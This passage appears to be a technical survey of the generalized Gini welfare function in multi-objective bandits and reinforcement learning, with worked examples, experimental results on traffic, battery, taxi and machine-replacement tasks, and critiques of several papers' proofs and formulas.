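A multi-armed bandit models repeated decisions by a learner who does not know the options well. In each round, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and observes only that arm's result. The learner has to divide the rounds between trying unfamiliar arms and using those that have done well. Róbert Busa-Fekete and three co-authors applied the GGF to this problem in *Multi-objective Bandits*. Each arm returns a vector of D random costs between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know.

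The learner may use a mixed strategy, which picks each arm with some probability. Suppose three arms have costs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), which are the shortfalls of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) from a score of 10, divided by 10. With rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the cost version of the GGF is 2/3 for each of the first two arms and 0.6 for the third, so the third is the best single arm. Using the first two equally often gives average costs of (0.5, 0.5) and a GGF of 0.5, and the best mixture does not include the third arm. The learner can always find a best mixture that uses at most D arms.

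The paper measures regret on the average cost vector, so it uses the welfare of the average, taken over the rounds actually played. After T rounds, the regret is the GGF of the learner's average costs minus the GGF of the best mixture's expected costs. A learner that alternates between the first two arms has no regret after an even number of rounds, although the costs in each round have a GGF of 2/3.

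A learner that calculates the GGF of each observed cost vector and gives that number to an ordinary bandit algorithm minimizes the average of the GGFs instead of the GGF of the average costs. In the example, it settles on the third arm, and its regret converges to 0.1. This method can fail even when a single arm is optimal. Suppose one arm always costs (0.6, 0.6) and another costs (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The second arm's expected costs are (0.5, 0.5), so the learner should always choose it. But each of its cost vectors has a GGF of 2/3, so a learner that calculates the GGF before averaging will favor the first arm no matter how much data it collects.

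An earlier bandit method looks for all the Pareto-optimal arms and uses them equally often. With the three arms above, it would produce average costs of about (0.53, 0.53), because it would use the third arm as often as the other two.

### Learning the best mixture

The algorithm in *Multi-objective Bandits* adjusts the probabilities of the arms by gradient descent. It tries every arm once, starts with equal probabilities and then repeats these steps in each round t:

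1. Draw an arm from the current mixture, observe its costs and update the estimates of its average costs.
2. Use the estimates to calculate the mixture's expected cost on each objective. Sort these costs from largest to smallest and give each objective the weight of its rank.
3. Calculate each arm's weighted cost with those weights, and lower the arm's probability by the weighted cost times a step size ηₜ.
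4. Replace the result with the nearest valid mixture in which every arm has a probability of at least ηₜ/K.

For example, suppose the current probabilities of the three arms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimates are exact. The expected costs are 0.42 and 0.62, so the second objective gets the weight 2/3. The arms' weighted costs are then 2/3, 1/3 and 0.6. A step size of 0.3 changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.02, which add up to only 0.52. Adding 0.16 to each gives the nearest valid mixture, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and the GGF of the expected costs falls from 0.553 to 0.535.

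The minimum probability in the last step forces the learner to keep exploring. Without it, an arm with a few unlucky early results could drop to a probability of zero, and the learner would never correct its estimate. The step size is proportional to 1/√t, so the minimum shrinks and the set of permitted mixtures expands as the estimates improve. (In the first rounds the paper's formula can exceed 1, and then no mixture satisfies the minimum. With five arms and a failure probability of 0.1, this lasts until round 19, so a program has to cap the step size.)

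The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough T, the GGF of the averaged mixture exceeds the optimum by at most

2L √(6D ln³(8DKT²/δ)/T).

L is the largest rate at which the GGF can change as the costs change. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks as 1/√T. It grows with the square root of the number of objectives but only logarithmically with the number of arms. The learner's actual average costs differ from those of the averaged mixture by an amount of the same order, so the regret shrinks at the same rate. Even with one objective, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

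Proving this takes some care because the estimates and the mixture affect each other. Using an arm often makes its estimates accurate. The estimates for rarely used arms may be poor, but those arms have so little probability in the mixture that the errors hardly affect its expected costs.

The requirement that T be large enough is a serious limitation. The threshold depends on features of the problem, such as how quickly the GGF worsens as the learner moves away from the best mixtures and how small a probability those mixtures give to an arm they need. With 20 arms and 5 objectives, the proof requires the natural logarithm of T to be at least about 2,000. The theorem therefore establishes the eventual rate but gives no useful guarantee for runs of practical length. The experiments are better evidence for those runs.

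### The synthetic and battery tests

The synthetic tests used 5 or 20 arms and 5 or 10 objectives, with rank weights that were each half the one before. Every cost was 0 or 1, and the researchers drew the probability of a 1 at random for each arm and objective. They repeated each test 100 times with new arms. For comparison, they ran a learner that solves the linear program for the GGF in every round, using the current estimates and the same minimum probabilities.

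The average regret of both learners approached zero. On the harder problems with 20 arms, the linear program did better in the early rounds, typically the first 5,000, because it finds the best mixture for the current estimates immediately, while gradient descent approaches it in small steps. But solving a linear program in every round takes much more computing time. Gradient descent is the better choice when rounds are plentiful and easy to run, and the linear program is better when each round is expensive, as it would be in a medical trial.

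In the second test, the learner managed a simulated electric battery with four cells. Each cell had three costs, for its charge, temperature and ageing, which made 12 objectives. The arms were 10 controllers that balance the cells in different ways. In each round the learner chose a controller, the simulator ran it with a random pattern of power use, and the learner observed the 12 costs. The researchers did not know the controllers' true average costs, so to calculate the regret they estimated them from 100,000 simulator runs per controller.

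Over 100 repetitions, both learners found mixtures that were much better than any single controller, which is good evidence that mixing can matter in a realistic problem. The linear program again needed fewer rounds but more computation. Neither test included a learner that converts each cost vector to a GGF value first, so the case against that shortcut rests only on theory.

For the battery, averaging over rounds suits ageing, which accumulates, better than it suits temperature. A cell that alternates between overheating and running cool has a moderate average temperature, but the paper mentions that hot cells are more likely to explode.

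### Later bandit work

A recommender system also has some information about each user before it chooses, and the best choice depends on the user. *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking* (Do, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to such cases for any known concave function of the average rewards, including the GGF. A mixture now has to specify probabilities for every possible user, so adjusting them directly is impractical.

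Their method adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to learning by taking the weights from a running average of the rewards. If the average so far is (6, 3), the second objective has the lower average, so the next rewards get weights of 1/3 and 2/3. An ordinary bandit algorithm can maximize the weighted total, and the method updates the weights as the average changes. Because it does not sort each new reward vector separately, as the failed shortcut does, it correctly values an arm with noisy but balanced rewards. Like Do and Usunier's ranking algorithm, it smooths the GGF with the Moreau envelope.

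Do and colleagues prove that the regret is at most the ordinary algorithm's total regret divided by T, plus a term of order 1/√T. Good single-reward algorithms have a total regret of about √T, so the overall rate is the same as in the 2017 paper. In simulations with 50 arms and 5 or 20 objectives, one version of the method performed about as well as an algorithm that Mehrotra, Xue and Lalmas designed for a music streaming service in 2020, and both converged after about 100 rounds. The main advance over that algorithm was therefore the regret guarantee.

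The difference was larger when the system had to rank songs while limiting the Gini inequality of their exposure. The test used the 50 most active users and 50 most popular artists from the Last.fm data, with ten places in each ranking. One competing method, which explores overexposed items less, did well for the first 10,000 rounds and then got worse. After five million rounds, the new method gave users more of what they liked at every level of inequality than a method with minimum exposure quotas.

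Averaging over rounds is harder to defend when every round affects a different person, because a later success does not compensate someone who had a bad result. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) studies this case using another welfare function, the geometric mean of people's expected rewards. This function also depends on the rewards people could expect rather than the rewards they received.

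Other researchers avoid choosing a welfare function. In *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits*, Guan and Xu (2026) study rewards that need not come from fixed distributions. They define regret as the largest amount by which a single arm would have beaten the learner on every objective at once. They prove that a learner with a suitable algorithm can achieve the best possible worst-case regret rate by picking any one objective in advance and ignoring the rest.

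That makes learning easier, but it removes all protection against lopsided results. In an example from Guan and Xu, the learner collects total rewards of (T, 0), although one arm would have given (T, T). Their measure of regret is zero because that arm is no better on the first objective. With rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the GGF of the average rewards is 1/3 for the learner and 1 for that arm.

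## Reinforcement learning: training a policy on the function

Reinforcement learning covers problems where the learner's choice affects the next round, unlike in a bandit problem. At each step, the learner observes a state, such as the queues at a junction, and takes an action, such as giving some lanes a green light. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action. With several objectives, the reward is a vector with one number for each. The learner adds up each objective's rewards over time, usually multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The expected totals are the policy's score vector, and the aim is to find the policy whose score vector has the highest GGF. This is the welfare of the average outcome, because the totals are averaged over chance before they are sorted.

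*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) proposed this approach and tested it on a simulated junction with eight lanes. Over 20 runs, a standard learner that minimized the average wait reduced it to 420.72 simulator steps. A learner trained on the GGF averaged 427.05 steps, 1.5% longer, but spread the waiting more evenly across the lanes. A year later, *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* developed the theory and tested more algorithms on harder tasks.

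### Policies without memory

The paper proves that a policy can always achieve the highest GGF with a fixed rule based only on the current state, although it may have to choose its actions at random. Taking earlier events into account cannot raise the GGF further.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a simple example, adapted from a 1982 paper by White, that shows why. It has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action gives totals of (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10). Alternating between the first two actions gives about (15.8, 14.2), which beats (10, 10) on both objectives, but the policy has to remember its last action. Taking the first action with a probability of about 0.526 at every step, and the second otherwise, gives the same expected totals without memory. Choosing between them with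 equal probability gives (15, 15), which is slightly better under the GGF.

In general, expected totals depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Any policy has the same frequencies as some memoryless randomized policy. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also writes the GGF as a function of these frequencies. The totals are linear in the frequencies, so if the rewards and the chances of moving between states are known, a linear program of the kind Ogryczak and Śliwiński devised can find the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the learner has to discover the rewards and chances by trial and error.

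### Dependence on the starting state

Most reinforcement learning methods work backwards, finding the best actions in later states first and using the results to choose actions in earlier ones. This works for a single reward because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the learner got there, but under the GGF the best way to continue can depend on the path taken.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with rank weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The learner has collected (10, 0) and can end the task by adding either (0, 10) or (5, 5).

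| Last reward | GGF of the last reward alone | Total with (10, 0) | GGF of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

A learner that starts in the last state should take (5, 5). One that starts a step earlier, and collects (10, 0) on the way, should take (0, 10). A learner that works backwards from the last state chooses (5, 5) and gets a GGF of 7 instead of 10. The planner who kept tossing the coin again was inconsistent over time in the same way, but this example involves no randomness.

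The difficulty disappears if the learner maximizes the GGF of its average reward per step over unlimited time. A single reward of (10, 0) then makes no difference, because its share of the average shrinks to zero. The 2020 paper proves that some memoryless policy is best from every starting state if the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. This does not help with tasks that end, such as the one in the table.

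Practical algorithms mostly use discounted totals because they are easier to learn from. The paper therefore bounds how much long-run GGF a learner can lose this way. The bound shrinks as γ approaches 1 and is smaller when the policies settle quickly into their long-run pattern. The proof replaces the norm of a matrix with the size of its largest eigenvalue, which can be smaller, so the printed bound may be too small. In the traffic experiment, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference to the GGF score.

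### Adapting the algorithms

The first of the three algorithms that the paper adapts is the deep Q-network (DQN). It trains a neural network to predict the total future reward of each action, and then prefers the action with the highest prediction. The adapted version, GGF-DQN, predicts a vector for each action. After an action with reward r leads to a new state s′, the network adjusts its prediction towards

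r + γQ(s′, a*),

where Q is the network's own prediction and a* is the action in s′ that maximizes the GGF of r + γQ(s′, a). The network has to predict vectors because GGF values do not add up over time. The rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10) have a GGF of 2 each with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but their sum has a GGF of 10.

GGF-DQN applies the GGF to each possible next state separately, before averaging over them. The paper points out that it therefore optimizes only a lower bound on the intended objective. Suppose two next states are equally likely. In the first, the learner can get (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in the second, (0, 10) or (4, 4). With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, taking the unequal reward in both states gives expected totals of (5, 5), worth 5. GGF-DQN takes (4, 4) in both, because within each state (4, 4) is worth 4 and the unequal reward is worth 10/3. It also counts only the latest reward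 and future ones, so it can still make the mistake in the table if the (10, 0) came a step earlier. And because it chooses a single action for each state, it can't learn to randomize.

The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, are policy gradient methods. They adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, and the adapted versions repeat these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected total on each objective from the usual starting states.
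2. Sort the totals and give each objective the weight of its rank.
3. For each action taken, estimate how much better or worse than usual it turned out on each objective, multiply these differences by the weights and add them up.
4. Make actions with a positive sum more likely and the others less likely.

With four roads and halving weights, the road with the longest total wait has a weight of 8/15 and the road with the shortest has 1/15. A green light that saves the first road one minute is worthwhile unless it adds more than eight minutes to the wait on the road with the shortest total. The weights come from the totals of the whole policy, so these methods aim to maximize the welfare of the expected totals, and they can learn randomized policies. They are not guaranteed to find the best one, though. The GGF is concave in the expected totals, but the totals are not concave in the parameters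 of a neural network, so training can end at a policy that is better than nearby policies but may not be the best overall.

### The tests of 2020

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* compared each adapted algorithm with its original on three simulated tasks. The rank weights halved from one rank to the next.

| Task | Objectives | Actions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
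| Conservation | Scaled densities of sea otters and abalone | Five measures, such as stopping poachers | 50 |
| Traffic lights | Waiting times on four roads | Which lanes get a green light | 50 |
| Computer network | Bandwidth of 16 hosts, reduced when queues are long | Bandwidth for each host | 20 |

On all three tasks, each GGF version had a higher GGF score than the original algorithm and less variation between the objectives, but a lower total. In the conservation task, the GGF versions produced fewer animals overall but raised the density of the scarcer species, making the densities much more equal. The paper gives these results as charts and describes the loss at the junction as limited, which fits Weng's earlier figure of 1.5%.

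The GGF versions unsurprisingly scored higher on the GGF, since the original algorithms were maximizing something else. The more informative result is that the learners found balanced policies despite the problems with working backwards. GGF-DQN did well with the two species, but GGF-PPO was clearly better at the junction. The paper suggests that randomizing matters more there, which may be right. But ordinary DQN also had trouble with the average wait at the junction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomizing.

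Two extra tests gave similar results. With conservation weights of 10/11 and 1/11, the GGF versions again produced more balanced populations. When traffic varied across morning, afternoon, evening and night, GGF-PPO had a longer average wait than PPO but a much higher GGF score.

The network task is weaker evidence about balance. A host's score is the bandwidth the controller allocates to it, multiplied by a factor that depends on the longest queue and is the same for every host. Equal allocations therefore give equal scores, whatever each host needs. Keeping the queues short is the hard part, and a fixed policy that gave every host the maximum bandwidth had the lowest GGF score.

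### Keeping track of past rewards

A learner can avoid the mistake in the example with (10, 0) by including its accrued rewards in the state. It then adds the accrued rewards to each action's predicted future rewards and picks the action whose total has the highest GGF. With (10, 0) accrued, it correctly chooses (0, 10).

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that a policy with this kind of memory achieves a GGF at least as high as any policy without it. The paper states that the GGF is higher, but it cannot be strictly higher under the paper's own objective, the GGF of expected totals. By the 2020 result, some memoryless randomized policy is already optimal for a given start. In the example, the policy "always take (0, 10) in the last state" needs no memory, though the accrued rewards help the algorithm find it.

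Memory can improve the result when the aim is the average welfare, which is the expected GGF of the totals that actually occur. Suppose one of two users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the learner then gives 1 to either of them. A learner that remembers who received the first reward can always end with (1, 1), which is worth 1. Without memory, it ends with (2, 0) or (0, 2) half the time. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each of these is worth 2/3, so the average welfare is 5/6. Under the welfare of the average, a memoryless coin toss is as good as remembering, because each user's expected total is 1.

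The example is a two-user version of one in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023). That paper uses the geometric mean of the users' totals instead of the GGF, so the value is zero if any user's total is zero. With n users, a memoryless policy then averages only 1/n, while a policy with memory gets 1.

Fan and colleagues use the average of the welfare in each run, so that a policy that is unfair in every run does not count as fair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, which adjusts an already trained policy, argues instead that only the welfare of the average results properly guarantees fair treatment. This is the earlier dispute between equal results and equal chances, and it again matters whether later runs can make up for a bad one.

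The average welfare is also harder to optimize. Fan and colleagues prove that, for the geometric mean, even getting within a certain factor of the best value is NP-hard in a problem with no randomness, where the learner gives one item to one user at each step. The average GGF is hard to optimize for a similar reason. If two users value every item alike, finding the best policy also determines whether the items can be split into two piles of equal value, which is a classic NP-complete problem. Under the welfare of the average, the learner can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which user gets everything, since both users then have the same expected value.

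Their algorithm is an approximation because it keeps track of accrued rewards but predicts future rewards as if later choices will ignore them. In a simulated taxi service, it achieved a higher geometric mean than a version that made the same predictions but ignored accrued rewards when acting. The paper's argument that the predictions always converge fails near ties. It relies on each update bringing any two sets of predictions closer together, but if two actions have predictions of (4, 1) and (1, 4), a tiny change in either can switch the choice between them and shift the next update by 3 on each objective, before discounting.

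### One network for many weights

All these methods need the rank weights before training starts. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025; reposted 2026) instead trains one network that takes the weights as an input. During training, the algorithm draws weights at random and reuses the same experience under many sets of weights. A council could then choose its weights after training and get a policy for them immediately.

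The paper presents three algorithms. F-MDQ adapts Envelope, an earlier method that trains one network for many weighted sums, by replacing the weighted sum with the GGF. FN-MDQ adds the accrued rewards to the state. FNS-MDQ also randomizes its actions.

The printed formulas for FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ do not quite match their purpose. FN-MDQ's update rule applies the GGF to the predicted future rewards alone. With (10, 0) accrued, it would still choose (5, 5), because that vector's GGF is 5 and the alternative's is 2. The accrued rewards have to go inside the GGF, as they do when Fan and colleagues' algorithm acts. FNS-MDQ's rule multiplies each action's predicted vector by the action's probability, takes the GGF of each result and adds up the GGFs. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its GGF by the same number, so this sum is the probability-weighted average of the actions' GGFs,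 which cannot exceed the largest of them. The rule therefore scores a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) no higher than either outcome alone, even though the toss averages (5, 5).

The experiments used the two-species problem, a game of collecting gold, gems and stones on a 5-by-5 grid, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. Besides Envelope, the other methods compared were GPI, which selects the weights to train on next, and PCN, which takes a desired total for each objective as input. The table gives averages over five runs. Hypervolume is the volume of the space of possible scores that a method's policies dominate, measured from a worst-case point. The other figure is the number of undominated policies.

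| Method | Species: hypervolume (10⁴) | Policies | Collecting: hypervolume (10⁵) | Policies | Advertising: hypervolume (10⁹) | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 19.7 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 6.0 | 10.17 ± 0.22 | 43.5 |
| GPI | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 12.0 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 43.0 | 10.44 ± 0.86 | 41.0 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 5.6 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 19.8 | 10.55 ± 1.96 | 51.5 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 6.6 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 31.3 | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 48.0 |
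| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 11.7 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 33.5 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 52.2 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 15.4 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 36.1 | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 51.1 |

FNS-MDQ has the largest hypervolume on all three tasks, but only its lead in the collecting game is large compared with the variation between runs. On the advertising task, the methods are nearly tied. The paper claims only that its methods perform about as well as the others on these two measures, neither of which concerns balance.

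The three new methods also had the highest GGF scores on every task. In the collecting game, FNS-MDQ had the best score because it collected the most in total, even though its hauls were less even than those of the other two. But these scores are averaged over all the undominated policies each method found. A method such as Envelope is supposed to find lopsided policies as well as balanced ones, and the lopsided ones lower its average. A council that wanted balance would choose the policy with the highest GGF, so comparing the best policy from each set would be more relevant.

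### Whether weighted sums find the best policy

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* claims that methods such as Envelope already find a policy that maximizes the GGF. It states that the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weighted sum, always includes a policy with the highest GGF. If this is true, there is less reason to train on the GGF.

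The earlier options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are a counterexample for individual policies. (4, 4) never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, so a coverage set needs only the other two. But with rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3, (4, 4) has the highest GGF.

The proof fails because different orders of the weights can have different best policies. A policy's GGF is the smallest weighted sum it gets under any order of the weights. The proof shows only that, for each order, the set contains a policy that is best for that order. In this example, (10, 0) is best when the first objective has the weight 2/3, and (0, 10) is best when the second does. Each policy does poorly under the other order, and that lower sum is its GGF.

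The claim holds if the learner can mix policies. If it tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose one of the two extreme policies and follows that policy throughout, its expected totals are (5, 5), with a GGF of 5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a single policy can reproduce any such mixture, so that its expected totals are the weighted average of the original ones. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the attainable totals are guaranteed to form a convex set only if the learner may randomize. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a convex coverage set is enough for every increasing function of the totals if randomized policies are allowed.

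Some mixture of policies from the coverage set therefore maximizes the GGF. As with bandits, the mixture never needs more policies than there are objectives. The mixture can itself belong to the set, but only if the set includes every policy that ties for the best weighted sum. For example, at equal weights, (10, 0), (0, 10) and the coin toss all have a weighted sum of 5. A method that returns a finite list of policies need not include the coin toss, so the user may have to construct it.

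Mixing is not always acceptable. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of medical treatment, where deciding a patient's care by coin toss may be inappropriate. If the learner has to settle on one of the three options, it needs to find (4, 4), so it must train on the GGF or another function that is not a weighted sum. Siddique, Li and Cao acknowledge a related limitation, that their approach may miss policies in the inward-curving parts of the trade-off.

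### Several learners at once

A city with many junctions may prefer a separate controller at each one. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) extends the policy gradient method to this case. Each controller observes only its own users' rewards, so it cannot work out their ranks alone. During training, the controllers therefore share estimates of their users' totals and of how well recent actions turned out. Each controller then weights this information by rank, as a single learner would.

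A controller can't tell from the exchanged estimates whether a change in the GGF came from its own action or another controller's. Zimmer and colleagues give each controller two networks. The first learns to serve the controller's own users. The second takes the first network's suggestion and the neighbours' totals as input, and learns to raise the GGF. A controller whose users are badly off can follow the first network's suggestion. At the start of training, the controllers act on the first network. They then use the second more and more often, and from the halfway point they choose actions only with the second.

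In one test, ten characters collected resources on a grid, and those that collected more became bigger and faster. The version with two networks collected more resources in total than a version with one, and distributed them more evenly. FEN, an earlier method for fair cooperation, did worse on the total and the smallest share. Performance fell when the first network had random parameters, so the benefit did not come just from having a larger network.

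On a grid of nine junctions, the controllers trained on the GGF had the shortest total wait and a low maximum wait. In the single-controller tests, by contrast, balance made the total worse. The difference arises because the comparison here is with controllers that each minimize only the wait at their own junctions. These do not minimize the total, since they can send traffic into a neighbour's queue, and cooperation can reduce both the total and the inequality. The method's derivation assumes that each user depends on only one controller, which is untrue of traffic. Its convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that training gets within some distance of the best value, and that distance grows with the error from ignoring other controllers.

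In the same paper, methods that centrally estimated the value of everyone's actions produced more even results in a small scheduling task but performed poorly with the ten characters. *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) also lets each controller learn its own value estimates, and adds a version in which an attention mechanism selects what the controllers share during training.

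### Learning the rewards from people

Sometimes people can't write down the rewards but can say which of two behaviours they prefer. Siddique et al. (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons based on overall welfare to learn a separate reward function for each objective. They then train a policy to maximize the GGF of the learned rewards. The accuracy of these rewards limits how balanced the policy can be, because an error in one objective's reward can change that objective's rank and therefore its weight.

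*LEMUR* (2026) learns from several teachers who disagree about how much each objective matters. The components of the score vector are the teachers' utilities, so the GGF measures how well a policy serves the teachers as a group. The method learns a set of policies that cover the possible compromises. The researchers use the GGF, with halving weights, only after training, to find the best compromise in the set. On a simulated running robot, over five runs, that policy had a substantially higher GGF than the best one from a competing method. The same kind of comparison would have suited the coverage sets above, because it is based on the policy in each set that someone who wanted balance would choose.

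## Reusing methods built for plain sums

Training on the GGF means changing algorithms that were designed to maximize a single total, but sometimes the original algorithms are enough. If the scores belong to interchangeable people or machines, maximizing the plain sum also maximizes the GGF, as long as the policy treats them all alike. If the people or machines are not interchangeable, an operator can train a policy on the plain sum and push its choices towards balance while it is in use, but the results are less dependable.

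### Interchangeable machines

*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* studies separate processes that share a limited resource. Its test case is a group of machines that wear out and cost more to run as they age. The operator can replace only a few machines at each step, and this limit is the only link between them. Each machine's expected total reward is one component of the score vector. Balance between these rewards matters if, for example, each machine serves a different district.

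The problem is symmetric if all the machines wear out and earn rewards in the same way, replacing any of them uses the same resources, and swapping two machines' starting conditions gives an equally likely starting point.

Suppose a policy for two such machines gives expected totals of (12, 6). Swapping the machines' roles gives (6, 12). If the operator tosses a coin at the start to assign the roles, each machine's expected total is 9, and the sum is still 18. With more machines, the operator picks one of the possible assignments at random, and every machine's expected total becomes the mean.

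With weights that sum to 1, the GGF never exceeds the mean and equals it when all scores are the same. No policy can therefore have a GGF above the highest attainable mean. Drawing the roles at random reaches this limit whatever the rank weights are, so nobody has to choose them.

The operator doesn't have to draw roles, because the paper proves that some memoryless policy has the highest possible sum and is also symmetric, meaning that swapping two machines' conditions also swaps their chances of replacement. Every symmetric policy gives the machines equal expected totals, so the one with the highest sum has the highest GGF. Without the symmetry requirement, maximizing the sum may not maximize the GGF. The policy with totals of (12, 6) may also have the highest sum, but with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 its GGF is 8, compared with 9 for totals of (9, 9).

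The equality holds only for expected totals, so the result concerns the welfare of the average scores. In the earlier choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the toss has the higher expected sum but the lower average welfare. Assigning roles at random cannot raise the average welfare, because swapping two scores leaves the GGF of an actual outcome unchanged. For a similar reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee equal prospects to a machine known to be worn at the start.

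### A much smaller problem

A symmetric policy depends only on how many machines are in each condition. Seven machines with three possible conditions have 3⁷ = 2,187 joint states but only 36 sets of counts. If the operator can replace one machine at a time, the number of choices also falls from eight (none, or one of seven machines) to four (none, or a machine in one of three conditions).

| Seven machines | Full linear program for the GGF | Linear program with counts |
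|---|---|---|
| Variables | 17,510 | 144 |
| Constraints | 2,236 | 36 |
| Solving time | 138 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Total time | 864 seconds | 205 seconds |

The total time fell much less than the solving time. Nearly all of the remaining 205 seconds went into preparing the data, which still took about twelve times as long for seven machines as for six. The paper calculates the probability of moving from one set of counts to another by adding up the probabilities for individual machines, so the large number of joint states still slows the preparation.

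For larger groups, the paper uses a neural network trained on the plain sum. The network takes the fraction of machines in each condition and the available resources as input, and assigns a priority to each combination of condition and action. A sampling procedure then draws combinations in proportion to their priorities until the machines or resources run out. The network's size does not depend on the number of machines, so the same network can manage groups of different sizes.

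The table gives GGF scores for five machines under two assumptions about how running costs rise with age. Rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the rank weights halve at each rank, so no score can exceed 20. The Whittle index, a method from 1988 for maximizing plain sums, rates each machine separately and replaces those with the highest ratings.

| Method | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
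|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Network using counts | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Same network, trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Ordinary learner trained on the sum | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Replacing each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random choice | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle index comes within 0.3% of the optimum with quadratic costs, although it isn't designed for fairness, but falls 9% short with exponential costs. Replacing each machine in turn gives every machine the same number of replacements but ignores their condition, so it wastes some replacements. The ordinary learner has a separate output for each machine and no symmetry requirement. Its lower scores could come from unequal treatment or from a lower total, and the GGF scores alone can't separate the two.

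The count-based network also worked on groups of up to 100 machines, with the operator able to replace a tenth of them at each step. A network trained on ten machines did about as well on the larger groups as networks trained on those groups, and both had higher GGF scores than the Whittle index.

### Taxis and a central platform

Many shared systems also have a central operator with its own interests. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a taxi platform that sets prices, matches drivers with passengers and moves empty taxis. The objective is the platform's expected income plus λ times the GGF of the drivers' expected incomes. If the drivers are interchangeable, and it makes no difference to the platform which driver does what, the argument about random roles still holds, so the platform can replace the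 GGF with the drivers' mean income and look for the best symmetric policy.

The proof uses only the facts that the GGF is concave, is anonymous, and gives a list of equal scores their common value. The result therefore also covers some measures that are not GGFs, such as the geometric mean. It does not cover the number of drivers who earn more than a set amount, because that measure is not concave.

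Tu and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation based on New York taxi records, with 15 zones and 60 to 300 taxis. Their network achieved an objective value 19% to 26% higher than a method that also learned prices but planned trips only one step at a time. Since the objective includes the platform's income, this doesn't show that drivers' incomes became more equal. The network also chose actions faster, taking about 7 milliseconds with 300 taxis, compared with 28 for the other method.

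A rule that gave trips to the lowest-earning drivers first scored 38% to 48% below the network. The comparison is unfair, though, because the rule used a fixed price multiplier of 5.1, while the network's average multiplier fell from 3.0 with 60 taxis to 1.4 with 300. High prices deter passengers, so some of the gap probably comes from the pricing rather than from helping low earners first.

A smaller test with four zones is more informative about fairness. A policy based on counts decides how many taxis go to each place but not which ones. When the simulator always picked the taxis with the lowest numbers, the mean-income objective stayed about the same as with random picks, but the GGF objective was clearly lower. With 60 taxis and random picks, the mean-income objective was 45.9 and the GGF objective was 44.2. In theory they should be equal, and the gap probably comes from estimating incomes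 with a limited number of simulated runs. A platform whose software breaks ties by driver number could lose the fairness guarantee without any visible change in its total income.

### When the participants differ

The argument fails when swapping roles changes the total. For example, suppose the two villages share a fund of 10, and a unit of benefit costs 1 in the first village and 1.5 in the second. Spending everything in the first village gives (10, 0), and swapping the roles gives (0, 6.67). A coin toss between these plans has expected benefits of (5, 3.33), so it lowers the sum from 10 to 8.33 and still leaves the villages unequal. The plain sum is highest at (10, 0), while the GGF with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 is highest at (4, 4).

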